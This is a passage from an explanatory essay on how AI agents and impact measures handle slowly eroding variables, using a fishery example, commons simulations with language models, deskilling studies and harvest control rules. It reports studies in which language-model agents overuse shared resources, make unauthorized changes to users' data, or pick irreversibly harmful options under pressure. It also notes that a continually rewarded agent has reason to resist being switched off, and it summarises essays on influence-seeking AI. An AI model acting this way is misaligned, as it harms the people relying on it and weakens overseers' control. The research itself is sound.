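All of these penalties depend on the agent's model including K as a variable. If the model treats capacity as fixed at 100, it predicts the same capacity whether the agent fishes or stays in port, so the penalty for eroding capacity is zero with any baseline, rollout or weight. Impact measures can help when the objective omits a slow variable, but only if the agent's model includes it.

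An agent might instead learn about the seabed from experience, but it would have only one episode in a real fishery. The agents in the 2018 experiments explored for 10,000 episodes to learn which states they could reach, and every episode with a vase began with the vase unbroken.

Some advice for making impact measures practical could make this problem worse. Lindner and colleagues discuss a proposal by Stuart Armstrong and Benjamin Levinstein to describe the world coarsely, so that trivial differences don't hold an agent back. For example, an agent that forecasts demand for an online shop doesn't need to model every customer. That seems sensible, but a change of 0.2 percent a year in some quantity is easy to mistake for a trivial difference.

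### Which catch gets the blame

The choice of baseline matters most when the fish run out. Suppose the agent's model records whether any fish are left as well as the 500 levels of capacity, which makes 1,000 states. With irreversible damage and γ at 1, relative reachability gives these yearly penalties, before multiplying by β:

| Year of fishing | Capacity afterwards | Penalty with inaction baseline | Penalty with stepwise baseline |
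|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.8 | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| 50 | 90 | 0.10 | 0.002 |
| 101 | 79.8 | 0.20 | 0.002 |
| 102 (last fish caught) | 79.6 | 0.60 | 0.40 |

With the stepwise baseline, the agent's penalty for the last catch is twice its total penalty for the previous 101 years. This is fair in a narrow sense, because the last fish would have survived if the agent had left them alone that year. But with β at 30, the penalty would lead a short-sighted agent to use the damaging gear for a century and then stop, with less than 2,000 tonnes of fish left and a fifth of the seabed's capacity gone.

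Under the inaction baseline, a year of erosion adds 0.002 to the penalty in that year and every later one. For an agent with a yearly discount factor of 0.99, these additions total 0.2 after discounting. A penalty weight just above 5 would then be enough to make the agent choose the gentler gear, compared with 500 under the stepwise baseline.

Continuing to count past damage also gives the agent a reason to repair it. Krakovna and colleagues illustrated this in 2020 with an agent that opens the front door to go to a store. If it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase. With the stepwise baseline and rollouts, the agent is penalized for the vase when it opens the door. After that, the broken vase is the default outcome, so the agent gains nothing by closing the door. With the inaction baseline, it closes the door. Similarly, an agent that had already been penalized for damaging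 the seabed would have a reason to restore it under the inaction baseline, but not under the stepwise baseline.

The drawback is that unwanted offsetting returns. An agent rewarded for clearing a murky lake would have a reason to let it turn murky again after receiving the reward, since the lake would have stayed murky without the agent. Krakovna and colleagues propose rewarding the agent in every state where the task remains done. Lindner and colleagues reply that many tasks have no clear final state, and that an agent that keeps receiving rewards after finishing its task has a reason to resist being switched off.

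An inaction baseline that reaches back 50 years is also hard to calculate, because someone has to estimate what the sea would be like if the agent had never fished it, through 50 years of storms and changing currents. Lindner and colleagues write that in a chaotic environment even harmless actions can lead to a very different world, so the penalty may stop the agent from doing anything. They suggest comparing the probabilities of outcomes instead of two particular histories, but as of 2021 they had not seen anyone implement this.

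Doing nothing can be dangerous too. In the Goulburn-Broken catchment, inaction would now mean switching off the pumps that hold back the salty groundwater. An agent that ran the pumps badly might still look harmless compared with the resulting damage. Krakovna and colleagues described this problem in 2018 with the example of a car on a winding road. Doing nothing would cause a crash, so the agent would receive no penalty for spilling coffee in the car.

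### Would a longer rollout help?

In the fishery, simulating further ahead does not help the stepwise baseline predict the collapse, however long the rollout is. An inaction rollout assumes that the agent fishes this year and then stops for good, which would not destroy the stock in any year before the one in which the last fish are caught.

The rollout could assume instead that the agent continues as planned. Lindner and colleagues recommend exploring this for a different reason, because an agent allowed only one action in the simulation can jump but can't prepare to land. This rollout would show the collapse but would still attribute little of it to any one year's catch. If the agent skips a year of fishing and then carries on, the collapse comes about a year later, so the measure would count each catch only as bringing the collapse forward by about a year.

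Long rollouts help with a delayed response. In the Goulburn-Broken simulation, an agent in 1920 would have had to look 86 years ahead to see that the water table would reach the surface even if the trees grew back. The agents in the 2019 experiments looked only nine steps ahead. *Low impact agency* (2023) notes that a finite window misses any impact that comes after it ends, and that the agent still has an incentive to offset effects inside the window. A longer window also requires a model that stays accurate for longer.

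### How much a loss in 50 years counts

An agent that correctly forecasts a loss may still discount it. If each step is a year and the discount factor is γ, a loss 50 years away has a weight of γ^50, which is 0.005 if γ is 0.9 and 0.61 if γ is 0.99. The 2019 tests of attainable utility preservation used a default γ of 0.996, which gives a loss 50 steps away a weight of 0.82. The neural-network version of the future-tasks method used 0.95, which gives it a weight of 0.08.

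However, these factors apply to each step, and a step need not be a year. If the agent acts once a day, a factor of 0.996 gives a loss 50 years away a weight of about 10^−32. To give that loss a weight of about 0.6, the agent would need a factor of about 0.99997.

Raising the discount factor would give later effects more weight, but it makes learning harder. In one of the 2019 gridworlds, performance was best with a factor near 0.996 and fell as the factor approached 1, because the agent needed more experience to learn the auxiliary values. The 2018 study left out the undiscounted version of attainable utility because the calculation had trouble converging. Undiscounted relative reachability works, but it does not count slow reversible damage.

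Discounting matters less if the damage is irreversible and the model includes K. The agent then loses access to the highest level of capacity this year, not in 50 years, so relative reachability penalizes the loss immediately. Discounting still gives little weight to the eventual collapse.

In the 2022 theory, the timing of the correction also matters. If people have a 10 percent chance each year of giving the agent its true objective, the chance that they still haven't after 50 years is 0.9^50, or about 0.005. On average they would do so after ten years, with capacity still at about 98. However, the theorem assumes that the time of the correction doesn't depend on what has happened. In the fishery, the catch stays full, so the correction might come only after the collapse. Turner and colleagues show that as the expected wait grows without limit, the agent can do no better than maximize the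 average reward R̄. It would then protect the seabed only as far as doing so raised that average.

### Side effects of language-model agents

By 2026, much of the research had moved from gridworlds to language models that use tools such as email and code editors. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) connects the two by describing relative reachability as an earlier way to penalize an agent for making states unreachable. It adds that research on such effects in language-model agents has relied mostly on evaluation rather than training.

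*Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026), an evaluation of this kind, gave 11 models 201 office tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets, and compared every change they made with a list of what the user had authorized. The models made an unauthorized change in 15.2 percent of 2,211 runs, and in 12.8 percent of the runs that achieved the user's goal, so success at the task did not reliably show that a model had stayed within its authorization. Because the test checks each change against what the user permitted, it catches a message sent to the wrong person but would miss a long series of authorized changes that together did harm.

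Language models can also learn to avoid a gridworld side effect if they are warned when they cause one. *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026) placed Claude Sonnet and Gemini 3 Flash in the gridworld with the box and gave them a simple warning after dangerous steps. Both found the safe detour within a few rounds. When they received only the task reward, they dismissed the detour, and one rule they wrote for themselves was "Never move away from the goal's direction." In the fishery, someone would have to measure the seabed every year to give such a warning.

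*The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026) directly tests a penalty on agents that work for different teams and ask each other for favors that might harm an absent team. Penalizing the harm reduced its rate among risky favors from 43.9 to 24.1 percent. The agents also became less helpful, granting 70.5 percent of the favors instead of 77.5. Automatic feedback about which changes had caused later errors seemed more promising, because it could help agents find safer ways to grant a favor instead of refusing it. This feedback works only if the errors show up soon enough to trace.

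Other methods judge actions by whether anyone can undo them. *POLAR* (2026) gives each tool call a graded reversibility score, and *Revisable by Design* (2026) sorts actions by whether they can be reversed exactly, at a cost, or not at all. These methods should work well for deleted files and sent emails, but they may work less well for a coding agent whose shortcuts each make the software slightly harder to change, since any one shortcut is easy to rewrite. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026), a survey, lists gradual drift and delayed harm among the problems of long-running agents that current methods only partly address.

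Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, adapt attainable utility preservation to language-model agents and adjust the weight of the penalty automatically:

new λ = old λ + η × (ℓ − α)

Here ℓ is the loss people observe after an action, α is the average loss they are willing to accept, and η sets the speed of adjustment. The agent becomes more cautious after a failure and slightly less cautious after each step without one. In the fishery, if people recorded a loss only when the catch failed, λ would fall every year for a century while the seabed eroded. λ would rise if they surveyed the seabed each year and recorded any decline as a loss greater than α.

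## Have AI systems been seen to erode slow variables?

The calculations for impact measures applied formulas to an imaginary fishery. Since 2024, researchers have also put language models in charge of simulated resources that can run out, and recorded their actions. Researchers have separately studied whether using AI wears down something in people, such as the skill of doctors or programmers.

### Language models in a shared fishery

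In the best-known simulation, GovSim, five copies of a language model share a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month the agents privately choose how much to catch, then see one another's catches and discuss them. The remaining fish double by the next month, up to 100 tons, so the group can take 50 tons a month from a full lake indefinitely. If the stock falls below 5 tons, it never recovers.

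A small excess is enough to ruin this fishery if the agents never adjust. If they take 51 tons every month, the stock falls from 100 to 98, 94, 86, 70 and then 38, which is too little for a sixth catch. The catch looks normal for five months, as it did for a century under the fixed quota in the worked example. If the agents instead took half the stock each month, it would hold steady.

*Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) tested 15 models on this fishery and on a pasture and a river that follow the same arithmetic. GPT-4o did best, keeping the resource going for the full 12 months in 53.3 percent of its runs. Claude 3 Opus did so in 46.7 percent and GPT-4 Turbo in 40 percent. Most of the others never kept it going for the full year, and several destroyed it in the first month. These models are long out of date, so the survival rates are mainly of historical interest.

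The findings about why the agents failed may have aged better. When asked to choose a catch on its own, no model picked a sustainable amount more than 30 percent of the time, and scores on this test accounted for 92 percent of the variation in survival time between models. Survival rose by four months on average when a sentence was added to each agent's memory saying how much everyone could take before the stock would shrink. This suggests that poor forecasting was a large part of the problem, although the sentence also gave the agents the right answer. Greed mattered too. When a newcomer instructed to maximize its own profit joined a group of GPT-4o agents, the survival rate fell to 33.3 percent.

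*Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026), a study of agents with unequal power, also attributes most GovSim failures to weak reasoning about long-term consequences. But it cites a related test in which reasoning models contributed less to the group and avoided giving up resources to punish others, so better reasoning does not guarantee restraint.

GovSim tests agents' restraint more than their handling of slow variables, because the fish double every month and the agents know how many there are. The program sets the point of no return at 5 tons, so a collapse shows that the agents overused the resource, but not whether real resources have such a point.

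### When the capacity changes

The capacity of the lake in GovSim stays at 100. In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026), Rehm added two versions in which it shrinks. Each of the five agents needs 7 units of fish a round, or 35 altogether, and has to drop out if its catch and savings fall short. Eight models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Mini, played each version five times:

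| Capacity of the lake | Sustainable catch at the end | Runs in which anyone lasted 12 rounds | Runs in which nobody starved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays at 100 | 50 | 72.5% | 52.5% |
| Falls to 65 | 32.5 | 20% | 5% |
| Falls to 56 | 28 | 20% | 0% |

The middle row is the most informative. When capacity fell to 65, the lake could still feed all five agents on average over the 12 rounds if they saved some of their catch while it was full. The agents almost never managed this. In the harshest version, saving could not have been enough, so the zero there is only weak evidence about their foresight.

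The models were therefore bad at adapting to a slow decline, but they did not cause it, because the program lowered the capacity on a fixed schedule regardless of how much the agents caught.

Rehm also let agents write laws as short programs and vote on them after previewing what each law would do if it ran immediately. With a full lake, lawmaking raised the share of runs without starvation to 75 percent, but the gain was not statistically significant after correcting for multiple tests. With a shrinking lake, it made almost no difference. Extended reasoning helped more, raising the share of runs without starvation in the harshest version from 2.5 to 27.5 percent.

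In one of Rehm's side experiments, agents voted on a law to expel a named member. They approved it in 8.3 percent of votes when the expulsion was immediate, and in 54.7 percent when it was put off to a later round, so that the preview showed no effect. Two-thirds of the voters who saw a summary of the delayed law mentioned the expulsion in explaining their vote, so the agents had not simply missed it. A yes vote was not necessarily a mistake, because expelling someone may have been the right choice when the lake could not feed everyone. But an agent would protect groundwater poorly if it objected less to harm that a preview did not show.

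*Draining the Energy Commons* (2026), by Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, comes closer to the problem of slow variables, because heavy use damages the resource's capacity. Four copies of a model act as households that share an energy reserve of up to 60 kilowatt-hours. They are told to keep their own electricity running, and that drawing the reserve down heavily can reduce its future capacity. They can see the reserve's level and condition, but they cannot talk to one another.

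The reserve refills like the fish stock in the worked example, fastest when it is half full. After using their own batteries, the households together need 11 kilowatt-hours a round. When the reserve's maximum refill was at least that much, all three models looked after it. When the maximum was only 9.17, they emptied it in 29 of 30 runs, typically between rounds 14 and 20 of 24. It also lost 8 to 12 percent of its capacity, compared with 2.5 to 4.5 percent when supply could just match demand. At least 93 percent of the emergency electricity was bought in the second half of the run.

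The agents did hold back a little. If they had drawn 11 kilowatt-hours every round, the reserve would have run out in round 10 even without any loss of capacity. This also shows that the damage to capacity was a by-product. The reserve ran out mainly because the agents took more than it could replace, which they could see happening.

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues calculated that a planner acting for all four households would have preserved the reserve, as would selfish households that discounted the future by 5 percent a round. Selfish households that discounted it by 10 percent would have emptied the reserve much as the models did. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues point out that limited planning, a poor grasp of how the reserve refills, or a failure to coordinate could produce the same behavior, so the match does not show that the models discount the future. More reasoning effort greatly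 reduced the shortfall for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite but did not help GPT-5.4 Mini or Grok 4.3.

This experiment shows language models wearing down a slowly changing capacity more clearly than the other resource experiments do. However, the researchers supplied the equation that makes overuse so harmful, and two of the three models were small, cheap versions.

### Drift and pressure

A model may also start well and then do worse. In *BioBlue*, Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2025) gave GPT-4o Mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku simple tasks lasting 100 steps. In one, the model harvests a resource that regrows more slowly when less of it remains. Claude took too much and slowed the regrowth, while GPT let the resource fill up and then harvested too little. Neither settled on a steady, productive harvest. According to *Systematic runaway-optimiser-like LLM failure modes*, a summary by Pihlakas, Kuriakose and Datta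 Gupta, the model that overharvested never used up the resource entirely.

The failures were more striking when the models had to keep two quantities near a target of 100. In one run, GPT-4o Mini did this for about 40 steps, then began adding to one of them until it was more than 200 above the target. In another, it kept raising the amount it added by 5 and finished almost 11,000 above the target. The instructions had not changed, and the model's memory was far from full. Pihlakas and Kuriakose suggest that the model may have been copying its own recent pattern of actions, but they did not test this.

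Pihlakas and Kuriakose do not report how often such runs happened, and both models are old. Their results are useful mainly as a warning about short tests. Episodes in several of the impact-measure experiments lasted only 20 steps, so an agent that misbehaves only after 40 steps would pass them.

Pressure to meet a target can produce harm without any drift. In *Beyond the greenwash*, Northen and Wang (2026) gave models single decisions in which one option did irreversible harm for a quick gain. They used six levels of pressure, from neutral wording to instructions to treat one metric as the only goal and ignore side effects. Averaged over the levels, the open model Qwen3-30B chose the harmful option about 25 percent of the time. When a system prompt told it to talk about sustainability but base its decisions on the business metric, it chose that option 97 percent of the time.

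Further training on texts about outcomes that benefit people, nature and AI together cut the 25 percent to between 0.4 and 8.6 percent. The most heavily trained version was the least reliable of the three. These choices show that a manager's wording can undo a model's apparent concern for the environment. Because each was a one-off, they don't test how a model treats damage that builds up gradually.

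### Agents that learn by trial and error

Reinforcement-learning agents, which learn from a numerical reward over many attempts, have handled tipping points better than the language models handled shared resources. In 2022, Carl Boettiger's group at Berkeley trained one to manage an ecosystem drifting toward a tipping point, where each intervention reduced the agent's reward. The agent outperformed a simple rule of thumb.

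The following year, Felipe Montealegre-Mora, Boettiger and colleagues trained an agent on a simulated fishery with three interacting species. The agent outperformed the two standard kinds of fishing rule, one that leaves a fixed number of fish in the sea and one that catches a fixed share of them. It had learned a version of the first rule in which the number to leave depends on the population sizes of the other species.

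So an optimizer does not always wear down what it depends on. These agents had two advantages that a real fishery does not offer. They could practice on many simulated ecosystems, including ones that collapsed, and their reward included later outcomes in the simulation.

### Human skill

People's skills are a slow variable if they fade over months or years while AI keeps the output high. Colonoscopy is a good place to check for this because doctors already have a standard measure of performance, the share of examinations in which they find at least one adenoma (a growth that can turn into cancer).

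In 2025 Krzysztof Budzyń, Marcin Romańczyk and colleagues applied this measure to 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centers that had introduced AI detection software in late 2021. They looked only at examinations done without AI, in the three months before the software arrived and the three months after. The doctors found adenomas in 28.4 percent of 795 patients before and 22.4 percent of 648 patients after. The 95 percent confidence interval for the drop is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

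The study was not a randomized trial, and other things changed at the same time. The total number of examinations, including those with AI, rose from 795 to 1,382, so the doctors may have been more hurried or tired. In the later period, they found adenomas in 25.3 percent of patients examined with AI, a lower rate than they had achieved without AI in the earlier period. Randomized trials have generally found that such software raises detection, so lost skill is unlikely to be the whole explanation, and the patients or the working conditions had probably changed as well.

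If the drop does reflect a loss of skill, it is evidence that skill eroded quickly. Comparing two periods cannot show whether there is a threshold. To find out, researchers would have to follow doctors through different amounts of AI use and then see whether their performance recovered without it.

Experiments on learning have stronger designs. Hamsa Bastani and colleagues randomly assigned nearly a thousand Turkish high school students to practice mathematics with or without a chatbot. Compared with students who had no chatbot, those with an ordinary one scored 48 percent higher in practice but 17 percent lower on a later exam taken without it. A version that gave hints instead of answers raised practice scores even more and largely prevented the drop in exam scores.

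In early 2026 Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin reported a similar result for 52 programmers learning an unfamiliar software library. Those who used AI were not significantly faster, and they averaged 50 percent on a quiz afterward, compared with 67 percent for those who worked without it. The AI users who asked it to explain things did better than those who had it write the code. Both experiments show people failing to acquire a skill rather than losing one they had, but a profession may eventually lose the skill this way as its experienced members retire.

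### Shared knowledge and software

When programmers ask and answer questions on the website Stack Overflow, later readers can use the answers. Maria del Rio-Chanona, Nadzeya Laurentsyeva and Johannes Wachs compared the site with similar Russian and Chinese sites, whose users had less access to ChatGPT, and with mathematics forums, where ChatGPT was then less useful. They estimated that activity on Stack Overflow fell by about 25 percent within six months of ChatGPT's release. The old answers remained, but new ones were added more slowly. How much this matters depends on how quickly the old answers go out of date and whether programmers still need them.

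There is also some evidence on the earlier example of a coding agent that makes software harder to change. In 2025 Markus Borg and colleagues had developers add a feature to a program, some with AI and some without. Other developers then extended the resulting code without AI, and the researchers found no significant difference in how long this took. That is reassuring about a single change, but one change may barely move a slow variable.

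In a study covering a longer period, Hao He and colleagues compared open-source projects that had adopted Cursor, an AI coding tool, with similar projects that had not. The adopters produced much more code at first, but the gain soon faded. Warnings from automatic code checkers rose by about 30 percent and code complexity by about 40 percent, and both stayed high. The researchers' statistical analysis linked these increases to slower development later.

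This is probably the closest real-world match to the mechanism described for fisheries and farms. The measured output rose while something it depended on got worse, and the output then suffered. But the projects slowed down rather than collapsing. Developers can also rewrite complicated code, and better AI tools may make that easier. The study is observational, so projects that adopted Cursor may have differed from the others in ways the matching did not account for.

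### A model in which skill collapses

If skill does erode, it might level off at a lower value or collapse. Battu (2026), in *Automation and the Depreciation of Adaptive Capacity*, describes the conditions for a collapse with one equation:

dz/dt = ηsz^γ(1 − z) − ρ(1 − s)z

Here z is people's ability to handle unfamiliar problems, on a scale from 0 to 1, and s is how much they explore for themselves by diagnosing problems and testing solutions. Exploring builds this ability at a rate set by η, and the ability fades at a rate set by ρ when people do not explore. AI reduces exploring according to s = s₀ − αa, where a is the intensity of AI use, s₀ is the amount of exploring without AI, and α is how strongly AI replaces it.

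The exponent γ matters most. If it is greater than 1, rebuilding skill has increasing returns, meaning that an hour of practice helps people who are already skilled disproportionately more. According to Battu, this is because learning depends on mentors, established routines and prior knowledge, which disappear along with the skill.

Battu sets η = 4, ρ = 1, γ = 2, s₀ = 0.85 and α = 0.6. Skill is then steady where

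z(1 − z) = (1 − s)/(4s)

This has two solutions, a stable level and an unstable one below it. As AI use increases, the two approach each other, like the stable and unstable fish stocks, and they meet at an intensity of 0.583. The last column of the table shows what happens if γ is 1 instead and everything else stays the same:

| AI intensity | Stable skill, γ = 2 | Unstable skill, γ = 2 | Stable skill, γ = 1 |
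|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.96 |
| 0.25 | 0.88 | 0.12 | 0.89 |
| 0.5 | 0.71 | 0.29 | 0.80 |
| 0.583 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| 0.75 | none above zero | none | 0.63 |
| 1 | none above zero | none | 0.25 |

Without increasing returns, skill declines smoothly as AI use rises, rather than collapsing suddenly, and it comes back when people stop using AI. The versions with and without increasing returns are almost identical up to an intensity of 0.25, so data from light AI use could not tell them apart.

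With increasing returns, skill that has fallen below the unstable level does not recover by itself, which is the same hysteresis seen in lakes. With these numbers, people who gave up AI altogether would recover unless they had lost about 95 percent of the maximum skill. If they only cut back to an intensity of 0.5, skill below 0.29 would not recover. Battu argues that people below the unstable level need retraining or protected practice, because using less AI is not enough.

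The loss can also take a long time. The model's unit of time is how long a completely unused skill takes to fade to 37 percent of its starting level. If that unit is one year, skill at full AI intensity falls from 0.95 to the point of no return in about five years. At an intensity of 0.6, just past the threshold, the fall takes about 32 years, because skill declines very slowly around the middle of the scale. During that time, restoring the old conditions would still reverse the loss.

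Ordinary output would not reveal the decline while the familiar routine still suits the job, because skill in this model matters mainly when work changes. Battu pictures established ways of working as valleys separated by barriers. The rate at which people escape an outdated routine is roughly proportional to e^(−c/z), where z is skill and c grows with the height of the barrier. If c is 5, the fall in skill from 0.95 to 0.71 makes escape in a given year about a sixth as likely.

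The model's predictions reverse if α is negative, meaning that AI leads people to explore more. An assistant that asks for the user's diagnosis first, or that offers competing hypotheses to test, would raise the stable level of skill and lower the unstable one. The Turkish students with the hint-giving chatbot are weak evidence for this, because its careful design mostly removed the harm but didn't clearly make them better than students who had no chatbot.

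Battu chose the parameters for illustration and did not fit them to data, so 0.583 is not an estimate of a safe amount of AI use. The deskilling studies support the premise that AI can replace practice, but none of them measured whether rebuilding skill has increasing returns. To find out, Battu proposes bringing groups to the same level of AI use by different routes, some by increasing it and some by cutting back from a higher level, and then giving everyone an unfamiliar task. If only current use matters, the groups should do equally well.

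*AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, a 2026 paper by Daron Acemoglu, Dingwen Kong and Asuman Ozdaglar, models how AI could make shared knowledge collapse by weakening people's incentive to learn. In the model, a person who makes an effort to learn gains knowledge about their own situation and adds a little to the general knowledge that everyone shares. AI that gives accurate personal advice makes the effort less worthwhile, so people contribute less. With less general knowledge to build on, learning becomes even less worthwhile. If AI is accurate enough, and people readily cut their effort in response, general knowledge eventually disappears even though the personal advice is good.

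The two models place the feedback in different parts of the system, so they imply different remedies. Battu's model supports practice and retraining. Acemoglu and colleagues find that better ways of pooling what people learn always make a collapse less likely, and that AI advice can be too accurate for society's long-term good. Each model includes a feedback strong enough to produce a collapse, so their agreement that one is possible is not independent evidence that one will happen.

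### Claims about whole societies

The AI researcher Paul Christiano made a much broader argument in 2019, in *What failure looks like*. He argued that machine learning is better at achieving what people can measure, such as fewer reported crimes, than what they want, such as fewer crimes. He feared that as AI systems took over more decisions, people would slowly lose the ability to understand and correct what their institutions did. The essay also describes AI systems that seek influence and behave well until a shock, such as a war or a cyberattack, causes many of them to fail at once. Caribbean reefs similarly seemed healthy until a disease killed the urchins.

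The economist Robin Hanson replied that research on how employers control their workers does not show the problem getting worse as workers get smarter. That research is about humans, whose abilities may differ far less from each other's than from an advanced AI's, so it does not settle the question.

In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues describe something closer to a slow variable. They argue that economies and governments serve people partly because they need people as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. If AI can fill those roles, that need weakens. People with less economic power may then have less political influence to protect what remains, and this feedback could make the loss permanent even if no AI system disobeys anyone.

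Critics object that people with obedient AI systems could ask them for warnings and for help acting together, and could live on income from property instead of wages. Kulveit and colleagues expect competition to punish those who slow down to keep humans involved. They also point to states that live on oil revenue and depend less on their taxpayers. The comparison supports the idea that such dependence matters, but Norway has a lot of oil and a responsive government, so depending less on taxpayers does not always make a state less responsive to them. There is little direct evidence yet that AI has made institutions need people less, and none that shows a threshold below which the loss sustains itself.

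*Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues, 2026) makes a related argument about AI systems trained as if the world would not react to them. It argues that the harder such a system exploits patterns in past data, the faster people and other systems adapt, until the patterns no longer hold. In one hypothetical example, radiologists at a hospital lose the ability to catch the AI's mistakes and approve its suggestions, and the AI then learns from those approvals. This would create a self-reinforcing loop, which the colonoscopy data cannot show. A hospital could test for it by having doctors read some scans without AI every year and checking whether their error rate keeps rising after AI use has leveled off.

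## How could an agent be made to protect slow variables?

Fishery managers have spent decades looking for ways to take a large catch without destroying the stock. Their main tool is a harvest control rule, an advance agreement on how heavily boats may fish at each stock size. The rule is meant to replace the yearly argument over quotas. In 1989, that argument ended with a Canadian minister allowing almost twice the cod catch that the managers' target implied.

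### Deciding in advance when to fish less

Fisheries and Oceans Canada's *A fishery decision-making framework incorporating the precautionary approach* gives a default rule for stocks that have no rule of their own. It uses the same two boundaries as the northern cod assessment, 80 and 40 percent of the biomass that gives the maximum yield. Boats may fish at the full rate above the upper one and should catch as little as possible at or below the lower one. Between those two reference points, the permitted rate is

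F = F_MSY × (B − 0.4B_MSY) / (0.8B_MSY − 0.4B_MSY)

Here B is the current biomass, B_MSY is the biomass that gives the maximum yield, and F_MSY is the fishing rate that gives it. In the worked fishery, with K at 100 and r at 0.4, the maximum yield comes from a stock of 50 fished at 20 percent a year, so the reference points are 40 and 20:

| Stock | Share caught per year | Yearly catch |
|---|---|---|
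| 50 | 20% | 10 |
| 40 | 20% | 8 |
| 35 | 15% | 5.3 |
| 30 | 10% | 3 |
| 25 | 5% | 1.3 |
| 20 or less | 0% | 0 |

Under the framework, the two points must be far enough apart for managers to notice a decline and for their response to take effect. They should be farther apart if managers are unsure where the lower point belongs.

This rule prevents the collapse in the worked example. After a century of erosion, it leaves a stock of about 40 and a catch of about 8, compared with a stock of only 8.5 under the fixed quota. The falling catch also serves as a warning, as it does under fixed effort.

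But the gear is still damaging the seabed. The rule responds to the number of fish, and nothing in it slows the loss of K. What else an agent needs depends on which of the four causes described earlier is letting the slow variable run down:

| Cause | What resource managers do | What an agent would need |
|---|---|---|
| Missing from the objective | Set a limit on the variable itself | A constraint that a higher score cannot outweigh |
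| Missing from the model | Test each rule on many rival models | Testing in many different simulated environments |
| Nobody observes it | Run independent surveys and experiment | Measurements it does not control, and a pace that allows for them |
| The future is discounted | Apply the limit every year | A constraint that holds in every period, without discounting |

### A limit instead of a price

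An impact penalty sets a price on damage, and an agent will pay it if the reward is large enough. A constraint rules the damage out. The standard mathematical form is a constrained Markov decision process, whose theory Eitan Altman set out in a 1999 book. The agent maximizes

E[Σ γ^t r_t] subject to E[Σ γ^t c_t] ≤ d

where r_t is the reward at step t, c_t is a cost such as the capacity lost in that step, γ is the discount factor, E is an average over chance events, and d is the most cost the designer will accept.

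This formula is dangerous for slow variables because it discounts later losses and averages over possible outcomes. Suppose d is 5 units of capacity and γ is 0.99 a year. Because of discounting, an agent could spare the seabed for nearly 140 years, then erode it by 0.2 units a year until nothing was left, and still satisfy the constraint. Because of averaging, a 5 percent chance of immediately losing all 100 units also counts as a loss of 5. A safer constraint would require K to stay above 95 in every year, with high probability. This would deal with both discounting and the incomplete objective.

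Even then, the agent will probably use up whatever the limit allows. If it can choose between damaging gear that lands 9 and gentle gear that lands 8, it will use the damaging gear for 25 years, until K reaches 95, and then switch. Designers should therefore set the limit at a level where they would be happy for the variable to stay.

Researchers have tested constrained agents mostly on immediate harm. In Safety Gym, a set of simulated robot tasks that OpenAI released in 2019, the constraints limit events such as touching an obstacle. Success on these tasks is weak evidence that an agent would avoid damage that takes decades to develop.

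Like an auxiliary goal, a constraint works only if someone knows which variable to specify. For the coding agent described at the start, a designer who had thought of maintainability could ask an independent developer to make a standard change to the software every month, and require that the time needed for the change never rise by more than 20 percent.

People can also relax the limit as the system declines, as happened with the revised cod reference points. Fisheries and Oceans Canada advises against calculating reference points only from a period of low productivity, unless nobody expects better conditions to return. But refusing to update a rule can also do harm. In *Dynamic harvest control rules for fish stocks with time-varying productivity*, Collie, Bell and colleagues (2026) simulated three stocks and found that updated rules could keep more fish in the sea during poor periods and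 yield more in good ones. Updating worked best when productivity changed strongly for decades and managers could respond quickly. With weaker signals or longer delays, a fixed rule did better.

In the fishery example, recalculating the reference points can make the rule laxer or stricter, which may be why the answer varies. If K falls to 60, the old reference points leave a stock of 36 and a catch of 5.8, while recalculated ones leave a stock of 30 and a catch of 6. If r falls to 0.2 instead, the old ones leave a stock of 33 and a catch of 4.4, while recalculating halves the full fishing rate and leaves a stock of 50 and a catch of 5. An agent could reasonably apply stricter updates automatically, but laxer ones should require approval from a person who gains nothing from the extra output.

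### Testing a rule on rival models

Like an impact penalty, a constraint on K does nothing if the agent's model treats K as fixed. Fishery scientists deal with doubtful models through management strategy evaluation, which tests a rule in simulation before anyone relies on it. As Punt, Butterworth and colleagues (2014) describe in *Management strategy evaluation*, analysts first express the managers' aims as numbers, such as the average catch and how much it varies. They then build several "operating models" with different assumptions about how the fish might grow, how accurate the surveys are, and how far boats obey the quota. Finally, they apply each candidate rule to each model for many simulated years.

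The rule receives only the imperfect data a real manager would have. Its catch limits change the simulated stock, which changes the next year's data. Punt and colleagues consider this feedback essential, because a forecast that holds the catch limit fixed overstates the risk if managers would react to bad news.

The way analysts combine results from different models can determine whether a slow variable is protected. Suppose they simulate 200 years of the fishery in 20 models, and the gear damages the seabed in only one. The quota of 9 lands 1,800 in each of the other 19 models and about 910 in that one, an average of about 1,755. The gentle gear lands 1,600 in every model. Analysts would therefore choose the damaging gear if they compared averages, but the gentle gear if they compared worst cases. Punt and colleagues recommend ranking the models by plausibility and considering minimum standards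 that every rule must meet. Such a standard could exclude any rule that destroys the stock in a plausible model.

They also advise covering a range of possibilities wide enough that later discoveries usually narrow it. But if none of the 20 models includes the seabed, the quota of 9 passes every test. To handle such surprises, a good procedure schedules regular reviews and defines "exceptional circumstances" in which people may override the rule. An agent could similarly stop and ask for help when its observations fall outside the range in which people tested it.

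Robotics engineers already train machines in many simulations, randomly varying properties such as friction and weight. That works for properties the engineers think to vary. A comparable test for language-model agents would include a hidden eroding variable in only some environments. The shared-resource simulations are less demanding, because the agents are told which resource can run out.

### Have such rules rebuilt stocks?

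Southern bluefin tuna is the most encouraging case. Mongabay's *Indonesia falls short in bid to increase its share* (2025) reports that the population was at 5 percent of its historical size in 2010, and that the international commission responsible for it, CCSBT, adopted a simulation-tested rule in 2012. In 2026, CCSBT estimated the stock's reproductive output at 28 percent of its original level (range 21 to 37 percent), up from 23 percent in the 2023 assessment. The goal was 30 percent by 2035, and CCSBT now expects to reach it by 2028.

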